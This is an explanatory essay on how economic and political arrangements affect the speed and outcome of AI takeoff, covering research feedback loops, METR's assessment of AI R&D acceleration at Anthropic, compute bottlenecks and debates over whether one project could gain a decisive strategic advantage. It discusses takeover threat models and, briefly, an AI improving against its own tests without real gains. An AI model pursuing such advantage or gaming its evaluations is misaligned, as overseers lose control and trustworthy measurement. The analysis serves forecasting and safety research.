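# How economic and political structure shapes AI takeoff

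## What takeoff means and what structure could change

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or in which AI makes the economy grow far faster than before. The idea reached a wide audience through *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and much of the early argument was about software, especially how hard it is to make an intelligent machine more intelligent. But AI developers also need money, chips and electricity. They compete with and copy one another, governments can stop them, and their customers may take years to reorganize their work around a new tool. *Structure* here means these economic and political arrangements: who competes, who owns and pays, who may copy or use AI, and who can forbid it. People disagree about whether structure changes the course of a takeoff or whether the technology alone determines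 it.

The definition combines a *capability takeoff*, in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with an *economic takeoff*, a large, lasting acceleration of growth in economic output. The human-level starting point is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though its definition varies. The *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson, 2023) defines AGI as AI that can do virtually every cognitive task a human can, including the thinking part of manual jobs, such as diagnosing a plumbing problem but not turning the wrench. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the RAND Corporation, requires only that AI can do most economically valuable work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

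### Two clocks

Bostrom timed a takeoff from the first human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, a fast one minutes to days. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, set out his model in *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 reading guide to the relevant chapter:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

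Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort doubles while recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows twice as fast. Bostrom expected effort to rise as machines reached human level, because success attracts investors, and to rise again once the AI did most of the improving itself. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. Grace did not think the argument held, but its first step is relevant here because it is a claim about investors.

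Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines takeoff speed by world output instead. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling starts. Without that order, almost any takeoff would count as slow, because output will normally double over any four years that contain a one-year doubling. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent recently. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be very fast by historical standards, since the shortest doubling in the historical series that Davidson uses took 15 years. A fast takeoff would skip a stage of acceleration, which has hardly ever happened before. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having earlier doubled in four times that number.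 It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, but any output figure for those periods is a rough reconstruction.

The two clocks can give very different readings when progress stays inside a laboratory. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is used in products and when it measurably affects productivity or security. Law, regulation or strategy can keep a system at the first stage. A developer might then go from AGI to superintelligence in six months while statisticians recorded ordinary growth. Bostrom's clock would show a moderate takeoff, while Christiano's would not have started. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes a similar pattern in the classic view of fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself for months while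 physical technology barely changes, then delivers centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, takes this to an extreme. In the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until a superintelligence abruptly ended the world. He expected weaker AI to have little effect on output, partly because designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval is still slow, and a self-driving car is no use if officials keep it off the road. His forecast therefore depends partly on an assumption about bureaucracy, though people usually treat it as a view about technology.

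Nor does a sudden jump in output require a sudden jump in AI. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. Put some invented numbers on that picture: an AI sector that starts at one ten-thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows at 3 percent. After two years total output is up by 7 percent and after three by 19 percent. The first one-year doubling starts a few weeks later, with no four-year doubling before it. The AI sector's growth rate never changed, and Christiano's test still returns "fast". Davidson points to a further way for the economy to outpace the machines: if firms take up more advanced systems more quickly, effects accelerate faster than capabilities do. (Whether output is a good yardstick at all is in dispute.)

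### Four outcomes

Structure might alter the speed of takeoff, by either measure, and the number of companies or states that can build the most capable systems of the day. It might also alter the chance of catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, as well as who benefits from the new abilities and who rules. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, divides the subject differently, into speed, continuity, the similarity of AI systems to one another and the concentration of power among them. These categories describe the takeoff well but cover little of its effect on people.

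These outcomes are loosely connected. Davidson argues that a faster takeoff leaves less time for progress to spread around the world, and so results in fewer relevant actors. That seems right all else equal, but other factors could outweigh speed. An effective chip embargo could leave one country alone at the front of a slow takeoff, and open publication could put twenty laboratories at the front of a fast one. A single arrangement can also improve one outcome and worsen another, so a claim that structure matters should specify which outcome it affects. For example, merging all developers into one would remove the pressure to race, but it would also give whoever controlled the merged developer a monopoly on the most powerful technology in existence.

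In the extreme case of few actors, one actor has what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other things large enough for complete world domination. Whether a lead is large enough depends on what the other actors have and what they see coming. Commenting on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Christiano made rough estimates for a project with a billion-dollar budget. A thousandfold rise in its productivity would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries, and a ten-thousandfold rise would give it only a modest fraction of world output. He thought an abrupt change in what counts as valuable was a more realistic path. A company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent if AI research capacity suddenly became what mattered. If the change came slowly, or if others anticipated it, the advantage would probably never form.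 Other readers in the same discussion proposed Cortés and Pizarro, who took empires with a few hundred men, as the model case. The reply was that imported disease contributed much to the conquests and that many local rebels joined the Spanish, so even this example depends partly on the politics of the losing side.

### The thesis and its rivals

Stated exactly, the thesis is a counterfactual: with the technical facts held fixed, different economic and political arrangements would give a different outcome. Write T for the technical facts, S and S′ for two feasible arrangements, and O for one of the four outcomes. The weak form says that structure shifts probabilities:

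P(O | T, S) ≠ P(O | T, S′)

In the strong form, structure decides the outcome, so that O is nearly certain under one arrangement and nearly impossible under the other, across the range of technical facts a reasonable person might expect. The weak form is hard to deny, but it tells us little unless we know the size of the shift, because a change of a tenth of a percentage point in the probability of O would satisfy it. The strong form would be very interesting if true, but it needs far more evidence than a few cases in which policy made a difference.

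Technological determinism gives society less influence over technology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes a strong version, in which technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates social change, and a weaker one, in which society has some influence but technical momentum has more. The weaker version is compatible with the weak thesis, and the two differ over how much influence society has.

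*The future of AI is already written*, by the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argues for a strong form of technological determinism, in which much the same technologies appear in much the same order whatever people choose. It compares humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can ban some technologies and promote others, but these barriers only delay the arrival. The paper acknowledges human cloning and American nuclear power as apparent counterexamples but gives them little weight. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that the argument leaves out agency, including the possibility that humanity gets better at acting together. Drago's *Technocalvinism* holds that people can advance some technologies ahead of others. *No True Scotland* adds historical evidence against determinism by collecting premodern societies whose technologies diverged in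 surprising ways, although it is uncertain how far such cases apply to a world in which states and firms watch one another closely.

Even if Mechanize is right, most of the thesis still holds, because the stream argument is about which technologies arrive. A barrier that delays them still changes the speed of takeoff, and a few years' delay could decide whether safety research is finished in time. The same technology can also be controlled by one actor or by fifty when it arrives.

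Determinism can also be about economic structure. Mechanize's version rests on economic incentives as well as physics, and incentives are part of structure. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of rival visions of AI, finds that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen rejects technological determinism in theory but treats the outcome of free markets as inevitable. DAIR, a research institute critical of the AI industry, is more pessimistic. By the study's account, it holds that existing institutions will steer AI towards inequality unless there is reform from below. Someone can therefore accept the strong thesis and still be a fatalist, believing that competition decides everything and that nobody can stop it. The word "feasible" matters in the definition because showing that a world with one cautious developer would go better is of limited use if there is no way to bring that world about.

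### Three routes

Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people then decide whether to walk through. But people also decide to build the technology, often because someone who wants to use it pays them to. Structure can therefore act both before a system exists, through the decisions of its builders, and after it leaves their hands.

*Inputs* are money, chips and permission. Sarma and colleagues list what could end the present expansion of AI: a technical plateau, a shortage of compute, tighter credit, public backlash or government intervention. Only the plateau is plainly technical. Progress does not rise neatly with inputs, however. Grace examined renewable energy, where public funding rose steeply around 1980, and found surprisingly little relation between funding and indicators of technical progress. This is only one technology, which she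 chose before she knew the result, but it is a reason not to assume that doubling the money doubles the speed of progress.

*Choices* are what developers do with their inputs, such as racing, withholding a model, or publishing the method. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a summary of his report, Davidson guesses that the step from AGI to superintelligence takes less than a year "absent humanity choosing to go slower", and adds that humanity should choose to go slower. His forecast comes from a model of chips and algorithms, but it also depends on that political choice.

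*Effects* are adoption (who uses the system and how soon) and distribution (who gets the proceeds). Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states speeds the adoption of foreign technology, because leaders fear attack or coercion if they fall behind. If so, the same invention spreads through the world faster in decades when states compete more intensely.

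The phrase "technical facts held fixed" is hard to apply when structure affects takeoff through inputs. Growth in training compute, for example, depends on economics and politics as well as technology. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. Chips improve much more slowly than that. Most of the growth comes from companies buying more of them, and the companies would stop if lenders cut off funding or a government refused to allow the necessary power stations. Davidson's measure of capability is also partly economic. He counts a task as one that AI can "readily" perform only if adapting the work to the AI would take less than a year and be profitable, which depends partly on wages.

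Two things therefore have to stay fixed: how much ability a given amount of compute, data and research effort produces, and how hard the resulting system is to make safe. The amounts of compute, data and effort may vary with structure. In Bostrom's fraction, structure mainly affects the numerator, optimization power, though Grace notes that restrictive regulation might also raise the denominator, recalcitrance, at least for human brain emulation.

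### One model, two owners

Suppose the same AI model, which can do the work of a competent scientist, is developed in two worlds. In one, three rival firms develop it within a few months of each other and sell access. In the other, a single state project develops it in secret.

The firms' customers fund the next model, and the revenue attracts more investment. Output starts to rise early, so a four-year doubling has a chance of coming before a one-year doubling. Rivalry lowers prices, which passes much of the benefit to users, and it makes each firm reluctant to spend six months on safety tests while the other two carry on. However, thousands of outsiders will use the model, and some will find its flaws and complain publicly.

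The state project has government funding, so it doesn't need customers. It can use every copy of the model for research into the next one, and that work will not show up in growth figures. If its directors believe that nobody else is close, they have time to stop and test. If they suspect that another country has a similar project, they may race harder than any firm, with fewer people in a position to object. Secrecy also provides the surprise that Christiano thought a decisive strategic advantage would need, and whoever commands the project decides who benefits.

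The state project would plausibly lead to fewer actors, more concentrated power and a later, sharper rise in output than the other world. Its effect on the fourth outcome, the chance of catastrophe, could go either way, because its freedom to pause lowers the risk while its lack of outside scrutiny raises it. This assumes that the model takes a while to produce its successor. If it could make itself superintelligent over a weekend, customers, rivals and ministers would have no time to respond, and structure would matter only through who already held the model and what precautions they had taken. If the process took two years, nearly every difference between the two worlds would have time to affect the outcome.

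## Can AI research speed itself up without the outside economy?

Suppose an AI system could do all the work of the people who build AI systems. Its developer could have thousands of copies working day and night to develop the next system, which would be better at the same research. This is the *research feedback loop*, and many people expect it to lead to an *intelligence explosion*, a runaway rise in AI ability. If the loop ran fast enough inside one company's data centres, customers, rivals and governments would have no time to respond.

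William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a numerical argument for such a speed-up in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. This difference has little effect on total research effort while AI labour is a small part of it. Once AI labour rivals human labour, total research effort starts to grow at roughly the AI rate.

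By their figures, much of this growth comes from outside the laboratory. Training *compute* (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them), most of which developers buy, grows about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Improvements after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, added roughly another threefold by Anthropic's informal estimate. Together, these multiply to about fortyfold a year. If developers stopped buying hardware, growth would fall to about ninefold a year, and only if algorithms kept improving at the same rate without bigger machines to test them on.

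Even with fast growth, economic and political structure would be irrelevant to AI takeoff only if four conditions held. AI would have to automate AI research, and the returns to that research would have to be high enough for progress to accelerate. The developer would have to sustain this process with resources it already owns. The resulting system would also have to be good at things other than AI research, or it would have little effect on the outside world.

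### When the loop accelerates

Let A be the level of AI software and E the research effort that goes into improving it. A standard way to connect them is:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant and λ (lambda) is the return to effort. It is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software that is twice as good gives twice as much research labour from the same chips, E is proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

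growth rate of A = c′ × A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If β is greater, the software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 0.1, so each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 7 percent. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take about 3.7 years, compared with five years at a steady pace. With β = 0.7, the exponent is −0.1, and the same improvement takes seven years. In the accelerating case, A becomes infinite in the equation after about seven and a half years, so the equation must stop holding before then.

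Passing the threshold is not enough to cause an explosion too fast for anyone to respond to. Near the threshold, the two cases differ by a few years. A takeoff lasting months requires either a much larger gap between λ and β or a very fast start. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, the accelerating case would reach a thousandfold increase in seven or eight months.

### Experiments need chips

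AI researchers still have to test their ideas, which takes compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Increasing either one alone speeds up progress, but with diminishing returns.

Suppose research effort in the equation above combines labour and compute with these weights, and the number of chips is fixed. When A doubles, labour doubles but compute for experiments does not, so effort rises by only 46 percent. The exponent becomes 0.55λ − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 it is now −0.17, so the loop that was accelerating slows down. It would accelerate only if β were below 0.33. (Better software may also make each experiment cheaper, which would win back part of the loss.)

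If compute grows at a steady rate, software in this example eventually grows at a steady rate too, about 1.6 times as fast as compute, because 0.17 × the growth rate of software must equal 0.27 × the growth rate of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of software in the long run. A loop like this could still produce very rapid progress, but its speed would depend on how quickly the developer could get more chips.

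Cotra describes a similar disagreement in an earlier post on Planned Obsolescence. In the fast view, software alone can drive the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In the slow view, the loop accelerates only once machines also automate the physical work behind AI, including chipmaking. Even the slow version would take only years to produce a world we would not recognize. But it would need factories, power stations and a lot of money, and outsiders would see it coming.

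### Who pays for the chips

A developer can start using AI to speed up AI research with the chips it already has. To add more chips, it needs funding, electricity and manufacturers with spare capacity. Chip factories and power stations can't be built in a month, however good the software is.

The money comes from investors and, increasingly, from customers. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualized rate of eightfold partway through 2026. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. It was unclear whether Anthropic could keep growing that fast once it made up most of the market.

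Customers also use chips that could otherwise do research. Suppose a developer splits its chips evenly between customers and research, and its revenue lets it double its total stock every year. If it cut off its customers, its research compute would double immediately but then stop growing because it would have no revenue. If it kept them, its research compute would reach the same level after one year, and by the end of the second year it would have used more compute on research in total. Dropping the customers makes sense if the loop will produce something decisive within about two years, or if somebody else will pay. A government might, as might investors who expected a large enough prize. A developer might also drop its customers because it feared a rival was about to do the same.

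Whether the loop is cut off from the economy is therefore partly a business decision that depends on how fast the developer expects the loop to run. A developer that expects superintelligence within months has little reason to care about next year's revenue.

### Models that include the money

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model was an early attempt to model the loop and its financing together. It uses *effective compute*, which is physical computation adjusted for better algorithms. Spending on chips and research raises effective compute, which lets AI perform more tasks, including research. This raises both output and the effort going into better chips and software. The model's user sets the rules for investment, which grows faster once AI has proved its economic value. Davidson gave roughly even odds that AI would go from readily performing a fifth of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value,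 to all of them in less than three years. At the time there was little direct evidence of AI speeding up AI research, so the result depended heavily on assumptions about how much compute each level of ability would need.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the choice of how much to invest in AI. It has three linked parts. The first turns spending on chips, chip factories and research into effective compute. The second divides that compute between training new systems and running existing ones, and turns it into automation by increasing both the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available for each one. The third calculates the effect on output, some of which goes back into AI. Spending more now means consuming less now, so the model solves for the investment path that gives the best total consumption over time.

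Several things can slow automation in *GATE*. The model makes rapid expansion more expensive than gradual expansion, so doubling the stock of data centres in one year costs more than doing it in three. It also accounts for limits on energy and the heat that a very large amount of computation would release into the environment. Users of the model can assume that investors are uncertain about how much compute full automation requires, or that they ignore the benefits their research brings to everyone else. Either assumption generally leads to lower investment and slower automation.

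*GATE* assumes that a benevolent planner chooses investment on behalf of the whole economy. Epoch AI did this to avoid arbitrary assumptions about markets. The simplification is reasonable, but it leaves the model with no rival developers and nobody who stands to win or lose control. *GATE* can show how a takeoff changes with investment, but not how it would differ between three competing firms and one state monopoly. It also leaves out the availability and quality of data, and treats all progress in algorithms as movement along a single scale.

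### What METR found at Anthropic

By late 2026 there was direct evidence that the loop had started. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and published its findings as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

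METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

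METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of it, perhaps 80 percent, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck (an input that improves slowly and so holds back everything else) that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

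Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the redactions. This omission matters because the dispute over whether the loop needs the outside economy is largely about bottlenecks. Sarma and colleagues, who consider the acceleration of AI research the most relevant early sign of a rapid gain in capability, had warned that competition would make laboratories reluctant to share such measurements.

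Independent evidence gives some support for an acceleration, but less for its cause. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new technique can speed up progress for a while even if humans do all the research. METR's later data are stronger evidence of acceleration because they include models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

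Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a true figure above two plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might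 already have crossed the threshold.

In a stock market filing at the start of November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement is good evidence of what the company believes is coming, but it is not a second measurement alongside METR's.

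### What a doubling implies

If capability is improving twice as fast, researchers must be getting much more than twice as much done. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains that capability depends on training compute as well as software. Suppose each had contributed half of the old rate of progress. If compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to increase ninefold to triple the rate of software progress.

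Cotra gets a range of four to nine after allowing for uncertainty in the first step. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up from internal models, which is surprisingly close to her estimate.

Other measurements are lower, though they measure different things. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming a line of code was worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents typically thought that AI tools had tripled their speed but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People who write code faster may write more code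 that nobody needs. METR saw reasons to doubt even the estimates of value.

Tadepalli questions how much of the acceleration is due to AI. If AI makes researchers several times more productive, a sensible company will also give them more compute for experiments. Counting this compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, since experiments and the main training runs are different uses of chips. AI arguably caused the extra spending by making it worthwhile, but Anthropic still needed a way to pay for the chips, and its revenue was growing tenfold a year. Anthropic has the best evidence of a feedback loop, but we can learn little from its experience about a loop that has to run without customers' money.

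Tadepalli's point could also weaken the best argument against compute bottlenecks. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thinks the first step is much stronger than he used to believe. On the second, he argues that labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress while compute growth has not accelerated. This would rule out the strong view, which he attributes to some economists, that the slower-growing input limits overall progress. But if growth in compute for experiments also accelerated, the strong view has not had a proper test. Davidson still thinks compute bottlenecks could appear later, and that some algorithms may only work, or only be discoverable, at larger scales.

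He now finds the third stage slightly stronger, since some recent progress came from techniques that made AI easier to improve. In his revised post, he stresses that the evidence supports both an earlier date for full automation and a higher chance of an explosion afterwards. He has updated strongly on the date but only moderately on the explosion, which he still thinks could go either way.

Under this equation, one doubling could be a one-time gain from automating a lot of work or the beginning of an explosion, because the two look much the same in the first year. With λ = 0.6 and the labour weight of 0.55 from before, a sudden tenfold increase in research labour at first makes software improve about 2.1 times as fast whether β is 0.1 or 0.7, because ideas have not yet had time to get harder to find. To tell the two cases apart, we need to see whether progress keeps accelerating after most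 of the research is automated. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, reaches superintelligence within a year. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even without further acceleration, and he believes that is already more than society can handle.

### Learning without a world to practise on

A self-improvement loop could work and still produce a system that is very good only at AI research. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that this would happen in an isolated data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An AI that improves itself against tests would get better at the tests, and nobody inside the data centre could tell how much of the improvement was real.

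He starts by observing that AI systems become good at what they can practise. Programming suits them because the internet is full of actual code, whereas for most jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. A model can read everything written about running a company without seeing the thousands of decisions and results that a manager learns from. Without such examples, it cannot benefit from learning more efficiently from each one.

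Reed argues that simulation cannot supply all the missing experience, because a simulator needs a definition of success and some of the relevant facts do not exist in advance. For example, whether customers want a product depends on preferences that they reveal only when they can buy it. He also argues that developers would need a wide range of real problems to find out which method of learning on the job was best. This makes it hard for an AI to invent a superb method inside the data centre and then use it to pick up everything else quickly once it left.

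Automatically graded benchmarks may overstate how well AI can program. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of programming ability. The same worry applies to the measurement at Anthropic, which covers benchmarks of well-specified tasks. METR is uncertain how closely those scores track broader ability in the real world.

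But Reed's argument mostly doesn't apply to AI research, because so much of it is programming with results that a computer can check. The same is true of hacking. A model could therefore become extremely dangerous without learning to run a company or negotiate a treaty. It might also need less practice than Reed thinks. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that slow, expensive experiments will hold back fields such as drug development, but they expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up a great deal. Progress in those fields could make the remaining experiments more productive.

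Today's developers have millions of users, who bring them real problems every day and often show whether the answer worked. This makes an explosion more plausible than it would be in a sealed data centre, but it also makes customers part of the feedback loop. If Reed is right, a developer that cut them off to free up chips would lose its best source of practice along with its revenue. Developers would also need firms' and governments' records of their own work, and those with good records could set terms for sharing them. Reed expects developers to respond by entering industries one at a time and running the businesses themselves, which would take years and be hard to keep secret.

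## How capabilities spread from one developer to another

A research feedback loop could run inside a single company or across a whole industry. In a *local* takeoff, discoveries stay with the developer that makes them, and one project ends up far ahead of the others. In a *global* takeoff, discoveries reach rivals so quickly that everyone speeds up together. Only a local takeoff is likely to give one developer a decisive strategic advantage.

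### The 2008 debate

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued with Yudkowsky about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI's sudden leap in ability through self-improvement.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and repeats the cycle until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools to help them build better ones. In 1968 they showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century long before most people did, yet he lost most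 of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson expected the same of AI. He divided an AI system into its *architecture*, meaning its most important and least modular features, and its *content*, the many small parts that developers can add or swap. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, and developers follow common standards, they can buy and copy each other's improvements, and it is hard to see how one project would get far ahead. A local takeoff would need a rapid series of powerful architectural insights. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which Hanson thought was far too little. He estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario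 required about sixty doublings in roughly a week. Yudkowsky replied that he expected the AI to take some years to reach a critical point, and then to improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it had advanced nanotechnology.

Despite their disagreement, Yudkowsky accepted every factor that Hanson listed as affecting how far the best competitor outperforms the rest. The gap is wider when competitors have very different resources or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It is narrower when information leaks, when competitors share standards and when they need inputs from each other. Yudkowsky added several factors, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

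Yudkowsky's main precedent for a local takeoff was the human brain. In his parable *Surprised by Brains*, two observers who have never seen intelligence argue about what early humans might achieve. The sceptic expects chimpanzees to keep up, since they share 95 percent of the human genome and could trade ideas with humans. The believer answers that a chimpanzee could never offer enough in return to justify the effort of explaining an idea to it. Hanson pointed out in the comments that useful genes can hardly cross from one species to another, so chimpanzees had no way to copy the human brain, whereas human inventions have since spread by imitation and communication. He asked why, in a society like ours that also contained some AIs, one AI's discoveries would not soon reach the others.

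Yudkowsky answered that the important discoveries would be changes to the AI's own mind, and nobody can install an improved algorithm in a human cortex. Other AIs would struggle to use these changes too, because two AIs that had each learned about apples would store the concept differently. An AI could edit its own code far more easily than it could sell the edit to an AI with different code. AIs clever enough to understand and rebuild each other's improvements could already do AI research, so the takeoff would have started before a market in improvements existed. He added that even if AIs did trade freely, humans would be like a country that nobody can invest in. That last point is a reason to fear a global takeoff, but it gives no reason to expect a local one.

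Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about secrecy. Yudkowsky said his argument would still work if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of".

Hanson has been right so far about whether AI systems can use each other's improvements. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the two men's predictions, favours him clearly on this point. Nearly all advanced AI now uses neural networks, and mostly one design, the transformer. A better transformer helps with speech and images as well as text. Developers routinely build parts of one trained network into another. They can sometimes merge two networks just by averaging their weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned. (Yudkowsky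 did better elsewhere. He dismissed Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, which Hanson thought promising.)

This removes the technical barrier that Yudkowsky expected, since rivals can use a discovery once they have it, but the developer can still refuse to share it. In Hanson's later description of a local explosion, quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), a small team starts with resources that are tiny on a global scale and soon outperforms the rest of the world combined at innovation or theft. Today's leading developers already spend billions on chips, so they start with much more than that team and have less far to go.

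### How hoarding builds a lead

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff. He accepts Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and puts the chance that one project could gain such an advantage at 30 percent or more.

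His argument starts with war. He believes that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world as it was thirty years earlier. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thinks Germany in 1939 would probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. No country ever got thirty years ahead of its contemporaries. But if progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be equivalent to a thirty-year one, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be.

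The usual objection is that one project could only get that far ahead if it innovated faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answers with a toy model in which each project decides whether to publish its innovations or hoard them. Everyone can use the public innovations, but only the project that made a hoarded innovation can use it. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which everyone starts from zero:

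| | Innovations made each month | Published | Usable after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 12 | None | 1,344 |
| Second project | 10 | None | 1,320 |
| Everyone else combined | 100 | All | 1,200 |

The leader made only a tenth of the year's innovations, but it can use more of them than anyone else. Its advantage over the second project grows by two innovations a month. So Kokotajlo is right that a project can lead and extend its lead without innovating more than the rest of the world.

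But this lead is very small. The second project gains 110 usable innovations a month, so it will reach the leader's current position in less than a week. If the second project published, the leader would be 144 innovations ahead after a year, a lead of nearly six weeks. At that rate, it would take 33 months to build a lead of about three and a half months. That is roughly the minimum Kokotajlo needs, and it would be enough only if progress were 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

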